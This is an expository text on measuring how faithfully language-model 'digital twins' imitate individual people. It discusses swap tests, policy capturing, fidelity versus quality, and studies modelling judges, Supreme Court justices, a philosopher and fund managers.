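Many studies check whether simulated people reproduce a group's results, such as the share who choose each answer. Suppose twenty models of twenty officers together refuse 30% of claims, just as the officers do. If someone shuffled the models among the officers, the models would still refuse 30% of claims overall, but nearly every officer would have the wrong model. A score that stays the same after such a shuffle can't be evidence that any model resembles its target person.

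Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested how far a model can achieve one kind of success without the other. They introduced the term statistical substitutability for how far a model's predictions can reduce the number of people a study has to measure without making its conclusions less valid or less precise. Their method combines answers from a smaller human sample with predictions for many more people. The human answers correct the models' average error, but the predictions make the result more precise only if they track which individuals answer high or low.

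Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, each comparing two groups who saw different versions of a question. They subtracted each group's average from the answers of people and models, then correlated what was left. This is close to a distinctive correlation, but it is calculated across people instead of cases.

In an experiment on framing, which tests whether wording changes people's choices, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their models. But the correlation between individuals and their own models was only 0.003, a failure that the group result alone would hide. An experiment on whether proportions sway people more than absolute numbers had the opposite result. Its individual correlation was the highest of all, at 0.26, but the models' average effect pointed in the wrong direction.

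The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. Noise in people's single answers must have lowered it but can't explain most of the shortfall. Even if people's answers were no more reliable than in Park and colleagues' money games, Spearman's correction would raise the correlation only to about 0.04.

The possible savings are small because they depend on the square of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.26, the models could reduce the variance of the estimate by at most 6.7%, and only with unlimited predictions. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.32 to make up for the missing participants in a study that recruited 90% of its planned sample. At the experiments' actual sample sizes, the models never made up for them in 500 simulations per experiment.

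The predictions in those experiments came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with newer models, on how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. This topic was more favourable because the models were given each person's party, which bears directly on the answer. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation with individuals, at 0.22. Qwen3.8-27B had a lower individual correlation, at 0.19, but a buyer comparing the two on group results would have chosen it, because its average error was 15.8 points against 23.3 for GPT-5.4.

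### Three scores on a German panel

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) scored accuracy, correlation across people and spread together. They built models of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has run since 1984, and tested them on 183 held-out questions. They compared 60 versions, which varied the language model (one of three open-weight models), the amount of personal material, the way it was presented (one of two), and whether the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

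Which model did best depended on the score. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, with a correlation of 0.50, while Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.59, with an accuracy of 76.7%. Giving Gemma 4 the last quarter of the personal material raised its accuracy from 77.2% to 78.8% but lowered its correlation from 0.54 to 0.50.

Different design choices also improved different scores. Giving the models a person's original questions and answers instead of a written summary raised the accuracy of two of the three models by 6 to 7 points but hardly changed any model's correlation. One reason may be that the summaries blurred positions on the scale. For example, one woman was asked whether she gets annoyed when others take her attention away. She chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, but the summary said only that she does not get annoyed. Written reasoning, by contrast,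 raised Qwen 3's correlation by 0.07 on average but hardly changed its accuracy.

These correlations are far higher than the mega-study's average of 0.20, which Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest is because the panel holds more information about how people differ. The type of question probably matters too, since more than half of the held-out questions concern migration, housing, work or income, and fewer than 4% concern attitudes and personality. Much of a household's situation can be inferred from other facts about it, and the held-out questions were chosen at random from the same pool as the personal material. As a baseline, Kinzinger and Hartmann ran Qwen 3 with no information about the person. It scored 65 to 66%, compared with 76.2% for the same version with all the personal material. The personal material clearly improved the score, but the baseline is a generic model, not the most common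 answer among Germans.

The average ratio of spreads was 0.88 for Gemma 4, 0.99 for Qwen 3 and 1.07 for Ministral 3. Qwen 3's ratio is close to the ideal of 1, but its average correlation was 0.43, and together these figures give a relative squared error of about 1.13. If these averages are typical of single questions, many of its versions predicted individuals with a larger squared error than the average answer would have.

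Pulling the predictions towards the average would reduce the error of even the version with a correlation of 0.59. Its relative error would be 0.82 at a ratio of 1 and 0.65 at a ratio of 0.59. The narrower predictions are better for an insurer that wants the best guess about one claims officer, but a researcher who wants a realistic imitation of the German population should leave the spread as it is.

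## Testing written reasons and the weight given to evidence

A model can match a person's past decisions while relying on different facts, and the difference may appear only when those facts occur in new combinations. Suppose a claims officer refuses claims mainly because customers report them late, while a model of the officer refuses them mainly because receipts are missing. If the late claims in the officer's record are also the ones without receipts, the model can match every decision in it. But if the insurer then introduces an app that stores receipts, and late claims start to arrive with them, the model will approve claims that the officer refuses.

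Held-out decisions from the old record can't reveal this problem, because the two facts always occur together there. The tester needs cases where one occurs without the other.

### How policy capturing works

Policy capturing is a way to estimate how much weight someone gives to each fact. The tester writes cases in which the facts vary independently, asks the person to judge them, and fits the weights that best reproduce the judgements. The tester then asks the model to judge the same cases, fits weights to its judgements in the same way, and compares the two sets of weights. In the invented example below, the officer and the model score eight claims from 0 to 100, with higher scores favouring refusal more strongly, and refuse any claim that scores 50 or more.

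| Reported late | Receipts missing | Earlier claims | Officer's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 20 | 20 |
| No | No | Yes | 35 | 35 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 70 | 70 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 85 | 85 |
| Yes | No | No | 60 | 30 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 75 | 45 |
| No | Yes | No | 30 | 60 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 45 | 75 |

The old record contains only the combinations in the first four rows, where the scores are identical. In the other four rows, the model makes the opposite decision every time.

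Because the eight claims cover every combination once, each weight is the difference between two averages. The officer's average score is 72.5 for late claims and 32.5 for claims reported on time, so lateness has a weight of 40. The same calculation gives 10 for missing receipts and 15 for earlier claims. The model's weights are 10 for lateness, 40 for missing receipts and 15 for earlier claims.

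Real judgements contain noise and real cases have more facts, so testers usually need a regression and many more cases. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) reviewed five decades of such regression studies, in which each person made 88 judgements on average.

Cosine similarity shows whether two sets of weights have the same proportions. It runs from −1 to 1:

cosine similarity = sum of (officer's weight × model's weight) / √(sum of officer's squared weights × sum of model's squared weights)

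Here the products add up to 1,025 and both sums of squares are 1,925, so the similarity is 0.53.

The similarity between the model's weights and the officer's should be compared with a peer baseline, just as accuracy should. If the officer's colleagues give the three facts average weights of 25, 25 and 15, the similarity between their weights and the officer's is 0.88. A model could therefore reach 0.88 without learning anything about this officer. Subtracting the colleagues' weights from both sets, much as a distinctive correlation does with decisions, leaves +15, −15 and 0 for the officer and −15, +15 and 0 for the model. The similarity is now −1, because the model and the officer differ from the colleagues in exactly opposite directions. For an upper reference point, the tester can split the officer's cases into two random halves, fit weights to each half and compare the two sets of weights.

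Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the weights, so a model that reacts half as strongly as the person to every fact still scores 1. It also leaves out general severity, as a distinctive correlation does. A simple set of weights can't express a rule such as "refuse late claims only if they are large". The tester can add combinations of facts to the regression, but each one requires more cases.

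Asking the person for their weights would be quicker than fitting them, but people only partly know their own weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI answers, makes this point from earlier research on self-insight. It adds that stated and fitted weights can also differ because the person judges inconsistently or has in mind a quality that the tester didn't measure.

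### The weights of a court and a bank

Weller and Barkett (2026) compared the weight language models give to evidence with the weight given by two organisations, one of which was the European Court of Human Rights, in *Whose Alignment?*. They took 1,000 of the court's decisions on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. They had a language model code each case for 45 yes-or-no features, such as delays or problems with legal representation. They then fitted one set of feature weights to the court's decisions and one to the decisions of each of ten language models.

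When the prompt gave no guidance on how the court decides, the similarity between the weights the models and the court gave to evidence ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Describing the court's weights in the prompt raised the similarity by 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but barely changed it for models that were already close to the court. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also matched more of its decisions (a correlation of 0.85 across models and prompts).

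GPT-5.4-mini reached the 0.84 similarity as a generic model, presumably because its training text covers human rights law well. A model of one judge could likewise score just as high by learning the law that all the judges apply. Weller and Barkett had no comparable second court, so they could not show how much of the similarity was particular to this one. The weights also describe the court only partially. Given one case with a violation and one without, the formula fitted to the court's decisions ranks them correctly about 71% of the time.

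The other organisation was a German bank, represented by a well-known set of 1,000 credit ratings. On a balanced sample of 600 applicants, five language models matched between 44% and 54% of the ratings, about as many as guessing would. A formula fitted to the bank's ratings matched 71.5%. The models were similarly accurate but rated applicants very differently. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of them as good risks, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% that way.

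The bank's ratings gave some weight to applicants' sex, marital status and foreign-worker status. When the prompt described the bank's weights, the models' weights moved closer to them on legitimate facts. For example, the share of weight they gave to the applicant's current account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. But the share given to foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models and stayed the same in the fifth. Weller and Barkett suggest that safety training may make models resist discriminatory rules, though the models may also be poor at adopting any unfamiliar policy. The models' near-chance accuracy makes it hard to tell which explanation is right.

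The weights the models reported could not replace fitted weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but that fact's share of the fitted weight was only 0.15 without guidance and 0.03 with it. A person model can likewise write an explanation that cites the right facts while its decisions depend on different ones.

A tester can check an explanation directly by changing the fact it cites. If a model of the claims officer refuses a claim "because it came six weeks late", the tester can resubmit the claim with an on-time report date and everything else unchanged. If the model's probability of refusal hardly changes over many such pairs, lateness wasn't the real reason. The tester can also show the officer both versions of each claim, some weeks apart, to see whether lateness matters as much to the officer as to the model.

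### Copies that decide better than the original

Fitted weights can also be more accurate than the person they come from. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, analysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had each used personality-test scores to place 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted weights for the 11 test scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the resulting formula predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist had.

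When Goldberg fitted the weights to a seventh of the patients and tested the formula on the rest, it still beat the psychologist in 79% of comparisons.

The formula wins because it applies the psychologist's weights in the same way every time. An equation from this line of research shows what it gains and loses:

person's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

All the terms are correlations:

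- *R*ₑ is how well the best formula for the diagnoses predicts them (0.46 in Goldberg's data).
- *R*ₛ is how well the formula for the psychologist predicts the psychologist's ratings (0.77 on average).
- *G* is how closely the two formulas' predictions agree (0.68).
- *C* is how closely the parts that the two formulas leave unexplained agree (0.08).

The formula for the psychologist has an accuracy of *G* × *R*ₑ, or 0.31. Multiplying by *R*ₛ lowers this by 0.07, to 0.24, because some ratings didn't follow the formula. The last term adds about 0.05 for useful patterns in the psychologist's ratings that the formula misses. The total is close to the psychologists' actual average accuracy of 0.28.

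The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had an accuracy of 0.35, and here a formula did slightly worse, at 0.33. This supports the explanation, because averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula could only lose useful patterns.

Later reviews agree that formulas fitted to people's judgements are more accurate than the people themselves, but disagree about how much. Across 259 tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average accuracy of 0.55 for people and 0.64 for the formulas. They calculated the second figure from the same cases that produced the weights, which tends to overstate a formula's accuracy. They also included laboratory tasks, and found that the formulas' advantage was smaller when people had more expertise.

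*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies that gave people feedback or a chance to learn, and included only tasks that resemble real decisions. The formula did better in 42 of 52 tasks, but the average gain was only 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts included zero. An employer that models an experienced professional should therefore not count on the model being more accurate than the professional.

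### Separate scores for fidelity and quality

When a person model disagrees with its target person and turns out to be right, it may have avoided a slip that the person wouldn't repeat, or it may have replaced one of the person's stable habits with a better rule. Both improve the decisions, but the second makes the model less like the person. Retesting the person can help distinguish the two cases.

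Fidelity and quality therefore need separate scores. For example, a loan officer might make the right decision in 80% of cases. One model matches 90% of the officer's decisions and is right in 82% of cases, while another matches 80% and is right in 88%. The second model is the better choice for a bank that wants good lending decisions, but the first is better for finding out how this officer would have handled last year's applications, even though it copies more of the officer's mistakes.

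Quality is often harder to score than fidelity. A refused applicant has no loan to repay, so the bank can't tell whether the refusal was right. A panel of experienced lenders could judge such cases without knowing which decisions came from the officer and which from a model.

The German credit ratings show that a high fidelity score isn't always desirable, because a perfect copy of the bank's policy would also have reproduced the weight it gave to sex and foreign-worker status. Fidelity measures only whether the model has the same policy, so somebody still has to decide whether the policy is worth copying.

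Tests of written reasoning should also score the quality of the reasoning separately from the outcome. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and several language models graded model-written assessments of human rights cases. The paper reports separately whether the model predicted the court's ruling, and doesn't treat that as a measure of how good the reasoning is. A model of a specific person also needs to be tested on whether it reasons like that person, because a model of a judge could write a sound, well-argued opinion that the judge would never have written.

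### Prose that resembles a judge's

Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026), in *JudgeMeNot*, trained language models to imitate the reasoning in individual Israeli judges' rulings. They trained each model first on a judge's raw rulings, then on questions and answers that other language models had made from those rulings. On three tasks, this produced text closer to the judge's own in wording, style and meaning than other methods did. They also report that the output was "indistinguishable from the reasoning of human judges".

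The graders seem to have been software, though that phrase suggests that human readers couldn't tell the difference. According to PaperNotes' online summary, *JudgeMeNot*, the test used a classifier trained to separate real text from generated text. It was right 49.8% of the time, about the same as guessing (50%). The classifier could separate the writing of two real judges 84.3% of the time, and real text from an untrained model's output 70.3% of the time, so it wasn't simply too weak to detect differences.

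Still, the test didn't distinguish better models from worse ones. A version trained only on the questions and answers fooled the classifier just as often (49.6%), although Razumenko and colleagues found it significantly worse on their similarity measures. A classifier that separates two judges may also rely on vocabulary or the kinds of case each judge hears.

The similarity measures are also flawed because they can miss a reversed conclusion. PaperNotes lists BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and word sequences, BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, and a comparison of how often each text uses each part of speech. Suppose a judge writes "The claimant's delay was not serious enough to refuse payment" and the model leaves out "not". All nine of the model's words appear in the judge's sentence, in the same order, but the model has reached the opposite conclusion.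 Comparisons of word counts and parts of speech would barely register the difference, and even a measure of meaning may give the pair a high score.

The questions could also have made the task easier, because a question written to fit a judge's answer may reveal part of that answer. Someone deciding a new case has no such question to start from. The models imitate single points of reasoning, not the argument of a whole ruling. These results don't measure how often a model would decide a case as its judge would. Measuring that requires held-out rulings, and a model could match the judge's decisions on those even if its writing was nothing like the judge's.

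### Telling a philosopher from his model

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) used human readers to test a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early language model, on his works. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. The 425 participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

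Guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, well below the 80% the researchers had predicted. Readers of a philosophy blog were correct 48% of the time, and ordinary participants did little better than guessing.

The experts' 51% doesn't mean that they were nearly guessing, as it would with two options. If an expert either recognises Dennett's answer or picks one of the five at random, the share recognised, *k*, follows from

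*k* + (1 − *k*)/5 = 0.51

which gives *k* = 0.39. On that simple assumption, the experts recognised about four answers in ten. The real Dennett was also up against four attempts at once, so a single convincing imitation was enough to mislead them.

Some of the model's answers misstated Dennett's views, so an answer can sound like him without agreeing with him. A model that always reached Dennett's conclusions but wrote flat, clumsy prose would fail the test, because readers would easily spot its answers. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3 and would probably fool more readers, but that still wouldn't show whether they had reproduced his views or only his style.

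To test judgement instead of style, an editor can rewrite the person's reasons and the model's in the same plain language, without changing any argument. The editor should also rewrite a colleague's reasons for the same case, for comparison. If readers who know the person could identify the original texts but not the rewritten ones, they were relying on style. If they can still pick out the person's reasons, the argument has something distinctive that the model hasn't captured.

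A classifier can run a similar comparison on a larger scale. *Lifting the American Supreme Court Veil* (2025) describes an algorithm trained on 4,069 opinions to estimate which of 17 Supreme Court justices wrote a text. Such an algorithm could show whether text from a model of one justice resembles that justice's writing more than that of the other 16. This amounts to a swap test for writing and is more informative than asking only whether a human wrote the text.

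### Who should grade the reasons

People can be too generous or too harsh when they grade copies of themselves. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*, a journalist describes questioning a model that the team behind Park and colleagues' study built from a two-hour interview. The model correctly guessed that the journalist's family had kept dogs, but invented an embarrassing fall at a college party. Its advice to "embrace uncertainty a bit more" closely matched what the journalist had written in a diary the day before. Even so, the journalist never felt that the model had captured their voice or thoughts.

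The advice felt personal, but it would suit many people who had just gone freelance. The journalist had no answers from a generic model or a model of somebody else to compare it with. A person who grades their own model should therefore see its explanations mixed, without labels, with those of a generic model and a model of a colleague. They should also write down their own reasons before reading any of the explanations, because a persuasive one can change how they remember their thinking.

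Close colleagues can recognise habits that the person doesn't notice, and they have less reason to feel flattered or offended. The Dennett experts are the nearest equivalent in these experiments, and their results suggest that even knowledgeable readers make many mistakes. Colleagues may also know the person mainly by reputation. If they think of an underwriter as cautious, they may choose the most cautious explanation, whoever wrote it.

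Strangers are poor judges of how closely a model resembles a person. Ordinary participants could hardly pick out Dennett's answers, so their failure is weak evidence of how good the model was. Strangers with professional training can still judge whether an argument is sound, but this measures the argument's quality rather than the model's fidelity.

Language models are the cheapest graders, but early evidence on them was discouraging. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave four models a short profile of a person and asked which of two answers that person would prefer. GPT-4, the best of them, averaged 72.5% correct over four data sets, where guessing would give 50%. In one data set, the profile practically stated the answer, and excluding that data set lowers GPT-4's average to about 65%.

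Dong and colleagues used a survey of American opinions to compare GPT-4 with strangers who saw the same profiles. GPT-4 was right on 187 of 300 questions, and the majority answer of three strangers was right on 190. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in the profiles, which often contained nothing relevant to the question. GPT-4 could partly tell when a profile lacked relevant information. On the full survey test, it was right 80% of the time when it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, but it was that certain on only 16% of the questions.

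Later work suggests that models predict a person's ratings more closely when they receive more of that person's writing. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) found this when using 42 people's written opinions on abortion to predict how they would rate five statements. Newer models alone don't remove the problem, however. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), a Chilean study of choices between policy proposals, found that models agreed with matched individuals on only 53% to 61% of choices in its main comparison. A simple predictor based on each proposal's popularity did better.

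A language model can also introduce its own errors. The order of the options can affect its answer, so *Represented but misread* (2026), which asked models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. If the grader and the person model are built on the same language model, both may favour the same default reasoning, and the grader could then mistake a generic explanation for a faithful one.

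Graders should first show that they can tell the target person's real reasons from a close colleague's, in a test where the answers are known. A grader who can't do this has no basis for judging the model. The comparison with the model then needs enough cases, because graders can miss a real difference in a small test, which makes the model look more faithful than it is. A grader who picks the person's reasons over the model's in 20 of 40 pairs seems to be guessing, but their true success rate could be between about 35% and 65%.

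## What tests on judges, fund managers and other experts have found

Judges and fund managers leave public records of hundreds or thousands of decisions, so researchers can test models of these people without their help. But the records rarely include a colleague's decision on the same case, or a second decision on it by the same person.

### Thirteen French custody judges

*The Judge Variable*, the study of 18,937 French appeal rulings on where a child should live, makes the most direct comparison between individual professionals and their profession. Each of the 13 presiding judges with more than 300 rulings has a separate model, trained on 246 to 659 of that judge's rulings. A pooled model was trained on about 9,600 rulings by other judges. The models use facts such as what each parent asked for to predict whether the child will live with the mother, the father or both in turn.

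The courts chose the mother in 67% of rulings, so a model that always predicted the mother would be 67% accurate. The study therefore uses macro-F1, which gives the three outcomes equal weight. Always predicting the mother scores about 27 out of 100 on this measure.

With random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, each judge's own model beat the pooled model on that judge's held-out rulings. The lead averaged 5.3 points and ranged from 0.2 to 14.6. With each of two other methods, the judge's own model did better on 9 of the 13 test sets. This is weaker evidence, because 13 coin tosses give 9 or more heads 13% of the time.

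The study also ran a large swap test, applying every judge's model to every other judge's test rulings. The random forests averaged 84.6 on their own judge's rulings and 78.5 on other judges' rulings. Differences in how long the judges' records were or how easy the judges were to predict could not produce this gap, so the models had learned something that differs between the judges' records. The pooled model did about as well as a typical colleague's model, despite training on at least 14 times as many rulings.

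The results for individual judges are much less reliable. A judge's own model was the best of the 13 on only six test sets, though chance would give about one. In the most striking failure, the model of a judge on Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, scored 84.7 on that judge's rulings, while the model of a judge in Besançon, in eastern France, scored 92.1 on the same rulings.

Chance can probably explain that result, though shared local habits can't. The Réunion judge's test set has only 72 rulings, and macro-F1 gives rare outcomes a lot of weight. In another judge's test set of 63 rulings, seven ordered shared residence and 41 were for the mother. Missing one of the seven lowers the model's success rate on shared residence about as much as missing six of the 41 lowers its success rate on rulings for the mother. The study is therefore better evidence about the 13 judges as a group than about any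 one of them.

### Personal habits or local practice

Even the group result may overstate how much the models learned about the judges. Any leakage through siblings' rulings, described earlier, would inflate both the gap in the swap test and the lead over the pooled model.

Local practice is another possible explanation. Most of the 13 judges sat in different courts, which may differ in their customs and in the families who come before them. But three of the judges sat in Caen and three in Lyon, including one who served in both, so these five can be compared with colleagues from the same court. On average, their own models scored 86.2 on their rulings, compared with 82.3 for models of other judges from the same court and 79.3 for models of judges from elsewhere.

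A colleague's model from the same court therefore closes about three of the seven points between a judge's own model and an outsider's. The other four points could reflect the judge's own habits or the sibling rulings. These figures are rough because they cover only five judges, but they suggest that comparing someone with their whole profession can make the habits of a workplace look like the person's own. French appeal courts also normally decide in panels, and the study assigns each ruling to the presiding judge, so some of the habits may belong to colleagues who regularly sat with that judge.

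The study also measured how much each random forest relied on different kinds of facts. The parents' requests and the child's wishes mattered most, with 43% to 57% of the total weight in the judges' own models. This is partly because French law lets judges rule only on what the parties ask for. Practical matters such as work and housing had 9% of the weight for the Réunion judge and 31% for the judge who served in both Caen and Lyon. This gap seems to reflect different judicial habits, but forests trained on a few hundred rulings can also differ by chance. Comparing forests trained on two halves of the same judge's record would show how large those chance differences are.

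Since March 2019, French law has prohibited anyone from reusing the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The penalties include up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €300,000. *The Judge Variable* replaces the judges' names with seven-letter dictionary words and keeps the real names separate from the outcomes. The pseudonyms let researchers study judges' habits but make it hard to retest a particular judge.

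### Nine justices on the same cases

The nine justices of the US Supreme Court normally all vote on every case, so each justice can be compared with peers who faced the same decision, which most court records don't allow. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) fine-tuned a language model on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The model predicted whether each justice would vote to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision, using information from that decision, the written arguments and the hearing. Stiglitz then tested it on 501 votes in 56 cases from the 2024 term.

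The Court mostly takes cases that it expects to reverse, so always predicting reversal is a strong baseline. The table also includes FantasySCOTUS, a website that collects people's predictions. The last row is an estimate from the published vote splits in 54 of the cases. A tie among the other eight justices counts as half right in this estimate.

| Prediction | Votes correct | Case outcomes correct |
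|---|---|---|
| Always reverse | 65% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS users | 81% | 76% |
| How most of the other eight justices voted | about 79% | |

The model beat the simple rule on case outcomes by five cases. On votes, it did worse than the peer baseline, though the comparison is uneven because the model had to predict before the justices announced their votes, whereas the peer baseline uses the votes themselves. Still, an accuracy of 74% is not by itself evidence that the model captures how individual justices vote.

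Cases that divided the Court provide better evidence. In a 6–3 case, predicting the same vote for all nine justices gets at most six votes right, or 67%. The model got 86% of the votes right in the nine 6–3 cases, so it must have learned differences between justices. But many 6–3 decisions set six conservatives against three liberals, and each justice's group would be enough to predict those votes.

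One of the model's mistakes suggests that it relied on such broad tendencies. In *Thompson v. United States*, it predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would uphold a conviction for making false statements to a bank regulator. Both voted to reverse, because the law covers false statements but not merely misleading ones. Stiglitz suggests that the model had learned their general scepticism towards criminal defendants but underestimated their commitment to the exact wording of laws.

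Raw accuracy is also misleading about which justices the model predicts best. The model was 74% accurate for Justice Kavanaugh and only 67% for Justice Alito. But the precision and recall that Stiglitz reports imply that Kavanaugh voted to reverse in about 74% of his cases and Alito in about 56%. The model therefore beat the simple rule by about 11 points for Alito but did no better than it for Kavanaugh. Its largest lead was about 17 points, for Justice Sotomayor.

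The model's probabilities contain more information than its yes-or-no predictions suggest. Its Brier score for votes was 0.17. A constant 65% chance of reversal would score about 0.23, which gives the model a Brier skill of about 0.25. This is a fairer comparison than the one Stiglitz makes, with a forecast that is certain of reversal every time and scores 0.35. A forecast based on how the other justices voted would be harder to beat.

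Some of the model's success also depends on the questions the justices ask at the hearing. These improved predictions a great deal for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, the two whom the model predicted most accurately, but hardly at all for Alito, Thomas and Barrett. Lawyers can use the questions to forecast a decision, but a model standing in for an absent justice wouldn't have them.

The later test term greatly reduces the risk of leakage but doesn't remove it. Other language models extracted the case information, and if their training data included the 2024 decisions, they could have introduced hints of the outcomes into the test. Stiglitz also published predictions for the following term before the Court decided the cases, which avoids this problem.

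### Predicting justices from anonymous profiles

Zheng and colleagues tested ten language models with anonymous profiles of the justices' legal views. The models averaged 61.7%, compared with the 50% that the design guarantees without a profile. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 71.2%, while GPT-5.6-Luna scored only 51.5%.

The design works much like a swap test between two justices who disagreed about the same case. At 61.7% accuracy, a model got both justices right more often than it got both wrong, by about 23 cases in every 100. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the difference was 42 in every 100.

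The profiles helped most with dissents, which are departure cases. Accuracy on dissents rose from 9% to 41%, while accuracy on the Court's own opinions fell from 91% to 83%. The models therefore still often gave the Court's answer, probably from memory, even when given a dissenter's profile.

As with Stiglitz's model, much of this success could come from knowing the justice's political camp. Zheng and colleagues removed the profile question closest to politics, which asks whether the law should favour limited or active government. Accuracy was still 10 points higher than with no profile, compared with about 12 points higher with the full profile. But other profile questions, such as whether the law may treat groups differently to correct disadvantages, also tend to divide liberals from conservatives. A harder test would give the model the profile of another justice from the same camp.

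The age of the opinions mattered less than their number. Giving recent opinions more weight raised the average gain only from 11.7 to 11.9 points. Using only the justice's most recent clear position on each question reduced the gain to 8.8, which suggests that a single opinion is a noisy guide to a justice's views.

### District judges and random assignment

Lower courts decide far more cases than the Supreme Court, but their judges usually sit alone, so a judge who seems lenient may just have received stronger claims. Random assignment largely solves this problem within a court, because each judge should receive a similar mix over many cases.

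Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 civil cases before 2,394 US district judges. To check whether cases were assigned to judges at random, they compared how often each judge received each type of case with the average for the same region and decade. Only 0.7% of the 18,355 comparisons showed a significant deviation.

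Plaintiffs won about 25% of cases overall, but for 38% of judges the plaintiffs' win rate differed significantly from that, compared with about 10% expected by chance. One judge found for the plaintiff in 107 of 158 cases and another in 20 of 330. Some of these differences come from where and when the cases were heard rather than from the judge, because win rates vary between regions and have fallen over time for most types of case. Random assignment can't remove such differences, since it applies only within a court at a given time.

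Mahari and Lera then tried to predict outcomes without any facts of the case. They summarised the rulings each judge had cited in the first 10% of the judge's cases as 30 numbers, and used these to predict the outcomes of the remaining cases. The test contained equal numbers of wins and losses for plaintiffs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For some types of case, the model's most confident predictions were right more than 65% of the time.

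The evidence for individual judges is much weaker. Among 224 judges with enough test cases, the model did significantly better than guessing for 22 and significantly worse for two. About 11 judges would be expected in each group by chance alone. After correcting for the number of judges tested, Mahari and Lera estimate that early citations significantly predict the decisions of 6% to 8% of judges.

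However, it isn't clear what these predictions show about the judges. A judge's early citations are the same for all of that judge's later cases, and the test included equal numbers of plaintiff wins and losses for each judge. A prediction based only on citations would never change for a given judge, so it would be right exactly half the time. Any higher score must also depend on something that varies between the judge's cases, such as the type of case, for which the study had separate models. A general preference for plaintiffs or defendants therefore can't explain the result.

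Early citations also reveal when and where a judge worked. In civil rights cases, the two most informative citations were to Supreme Court decisions from 1986, which no judge could have cited before then. Mahari and Lera acknowledge that a judge's court probably affects citations too. Comparing each judge with others from the same court and decade would show whether the citations contain anything more personal.

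### How much of a trade is the manager's own

Fund managers make far more recorded decisions than judges. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) studied 1,706 actively managed US share funds from 1990 to 2023. They trained models on five years of a fund's holdings, then tested them over the next two years on predicting whether the fund would buy, sell or hold each stock in the following quarter. They counted a change of less than 1% in the number of shares as holding.

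The models were right 71% of the time, compared with 52% for a baseline that always predicted the fund's most common action during the training period. The trades therefore follow patterns, but the patterns may not be specific to the manager. The models' inputs included the stock's recent performance, interest rates and how often funds with a similar style bought, sold or held. If funds that invest in fast-growing companies tend to buy the same kind of stock, a model can learn that from any one of them. Testing a model trained on other funds of the same style would show how much of the 71% accuracy comes from common practice.

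The data may also show managers holding when they actually traded. Some funds reported their holdings only twice a year, and Cohen and colleagues filled the gaps by carrying the last known figures forward. If a fund reports in June and December, its September figures will be copied from June, so every second quarter will appear to contain no trades. A model that sees eight quarters in a row can learn this pattern, but a baseline that always predicts the same action can't.

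Reuter (2025), in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, also objected to an earlier version of the paper at a conference, on the grounds that predicting the direction of a trade is very different from predicting its size and timing. Reuter also asked how much differences in predictability reflect the type of portfolio or money flowing in and out of the fund. When investors withdraw money, for example, a manager may have to sell stocks regardless of their opinion of them.

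Reuter had also asked ChatGPT to criticise the paper, and passed on its question about how much of the accuracy comes from stocks that the fund didn't trade. The results for smaller holdings make this a serious concern. Accuracy rose by about 0.2 percentage points with each step down a fund's list of holdings, from largest to smallest, or roughly 20 points between the largest and the hundredth. Cohen and colleagues suggest that managers pay less attention to small positions. A small holding that the manager leaves unchanged is easy to predict and reveals little about the manager's judgement.

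Even the patterns specific to a fund may not come from one person, since the funds had 3.6 managers on average. Funds with more managers were slightly harder to predict. Funds were easier to predict when their managers had more experience or ran more funds, and harder when the managers had invested more of their own money in them.

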